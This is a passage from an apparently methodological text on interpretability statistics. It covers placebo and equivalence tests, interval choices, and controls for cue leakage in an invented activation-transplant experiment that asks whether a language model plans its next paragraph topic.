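The unrelated donor leads to trucks in 5 percent of paragraphs and the self-patch in 4 percent. If we treat the arms as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 6 points. Inserting any foreign activation might therefore raise the rate by as much as 6 points, and might do so more for some donors than for others. A paper might miss this possibility and report that the placebo test had passed because the difference is far from significant.

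The test was also unlikely to reveal such a bias. If foreign activations raised the rate from 4 to 9 percent, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the increase about 65 percent of the time. By the formula for placebo tests given earlier, passing the test multiplies the odds that the design is sound by only $0.95/0.65$, or about 1.5.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that an effect is negligible. The researcher sets a margin in advance and declares a pass only if the whole interval around the estimate lies inside it. Shkolnikov, for example, required the 95 percent interval to lie within 0.05 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin needs a justification. Li and colleagues based their limit of 1 nat in the car-wash experiment on the typical size of the differences between the two answers' scores, about 3 nats.

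Hartman and Hidalgo propose using equivalence tests for placebo analyses in general. Eggers and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to the habit of treating an insignificant result as proof of no effect, but point out that an imprecise placebo test is uninformative under either approach. They also warn of "null-hacking", in which researchers adjust a placebo analysis until it is insignificant, or decide afterwards which analysis was the placebo. Registering the arms, the margin and the scoring rule in advance guards against both practices.

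With a margin of 5 points, the placebo arm in the invented experiment could not have passed. Its interval extends 5.3 points to either side of the estimate, so it would cross the margin even if the two rates were identical. A placebo with no true effect would pass about half the time with 80 prompt pairs and about 92 percent of the time with 160. The paired bootstrap would reduce the number of pairs needed. The placebo arms can therefore require a larger experiment than the main comparison, so the researcher should work out the required size before collecting data.

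A result of exactly zero can also mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an intervention left a measure of the output exactly unchanged in 2,975 of 2,988 cases for Qwen3-8B. The model always wrote its most probable token, and the intervention was seldom strong enough to make a different token the most probable. The paper therefore does not treat an interval from 0 to 0 as evidence of equivalence. Bootstrap intervals have a similar weakness. If no paragraph in an arm reaches the target, every resample also gives zero. Ma and Rui's bootstrap intervals for the line break in two smaller Gemma models run from 0 to 0. By contrast, a Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, extends to 4 percent for 0 successes in 100 independent samples.

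The unrelated donor tests for general disruption. A more direct placebo for the 12-point difference would compare two donors that share the next token but both lead away from trucks, such as "Monster movies" and "Monster waves". If their rates for trucks can differ by 12 points, ordinary variation between donors could explain the main result.

### From results to conclusions

In the table, "equivalent" means that the comparison has passed an equivalence test, and "exceeds" means that the whole interval lies above zero.

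| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The self-patch changes the text | The code has an error, and the other arms are uninterpretable |
| The unrelated donor exceeds the self-patch | Disruption or the scoring produces the target, so the researcher should find the cause first |
| The real donor is equivalent to the unrelated donor | The patch transfers no topic at this layer, provided that a positive control works |
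| The real donor exceeds the unrelated donor but is equivalent to the matched donor, with and without the prefix | The next token is enough to explain the effect |
| The real donor exceeds the matched donor without the prefix but is equivalent to it with the prefix | The difference depends on the opening words, through unequal delivery of the next token or through preparation for the target |
| With the prefix, the real donor exceeds the matched donor, and the same-target donor exceeds the unrelated donor | The activation holds information about the topic beyond the next token, from a plan or from the prompt |
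| With the prefix, the real donor exceeds the matched donor, but the same-target donor is equivalent to the unrelated donor | The information may depend on the original opening, or the other donor may hold it at another layer |
| An interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | This comparison is undecided and needs more prompt pairs |

The invented results mostly fit the sixth row. The interval for the 12-point difference is above zero. The same-target donor exceeds the unrelated donor by 15 points (interval about 7 to 23), but that figure comes from the version without the prefix. The comparison between the unrelated donor and the self-patch belongs in the last row.

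A researcher could report this result using the scheme Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, which lists every link a claim needs and labels each one supported, unsupported or assumed. Here, the data support the link between the activation and the topic by showing that the activation carries information about the topic beyond the next token. The claim that the activation holds a plan also requires that this information reflect something other than the prompt's wording, which the experiment only assumes.

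### What the design cannot exclude

Like other transplants, this one can't show that the model relies on the activation when nobody intervenes, and it could miss a plan spread over several layers or positions.

Cue leakage is the most serious gap. Only the prompts of the two donors that share the target contain the words "monster trucks", so all the results above could be the same if the activation carried only those words.

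The most useful extra control would be the donor suggested earlier, whose prompt mentions trucks but whose run leads to another topic first. To match the wording as well, the researcher rewrites the real donor's prompt to ask for paragraphs on a chore, monster trucks and monster movies, in that order. The cue-matched donor's prompt asks for the chore, monster movies and then monster trucks. Both prompts contain the same words, and the next word at the first paragraph break is "Monster" in both runs, but only the real donor's next paragraph is about trucks.

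Suppose that, with the forced prefix, the rewritten real donor still leads to trucks in 19 percent of paragraphs. If the cue-matched donor leads to trucks in 17 percent, having the words in the prompt explains nearly the whole effect. If it leads to trucks in 7 percent, having the words in the prompt isn't enough to explain the effect, and the activation must also reflect which topic comes next. The comparison is slightly biased against finding a plan, because the cue-matched activation may already represent trucks as the subject of the third paragraph. Because of this bias, a clear difference is more convincing and a null result is harder to interpret.

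Even a clear difference could mean only that the model looks up the next item in the request when it reaches the break. To test for more than that, the researcher needs a target that the prompt doesn't name. If donor runs on monster trucks reliably end with the safety of spectators, for example, that ending could be the target. The transplant would have to produce it more often than adding the words "monster trucks" to the recipient's prompt does.
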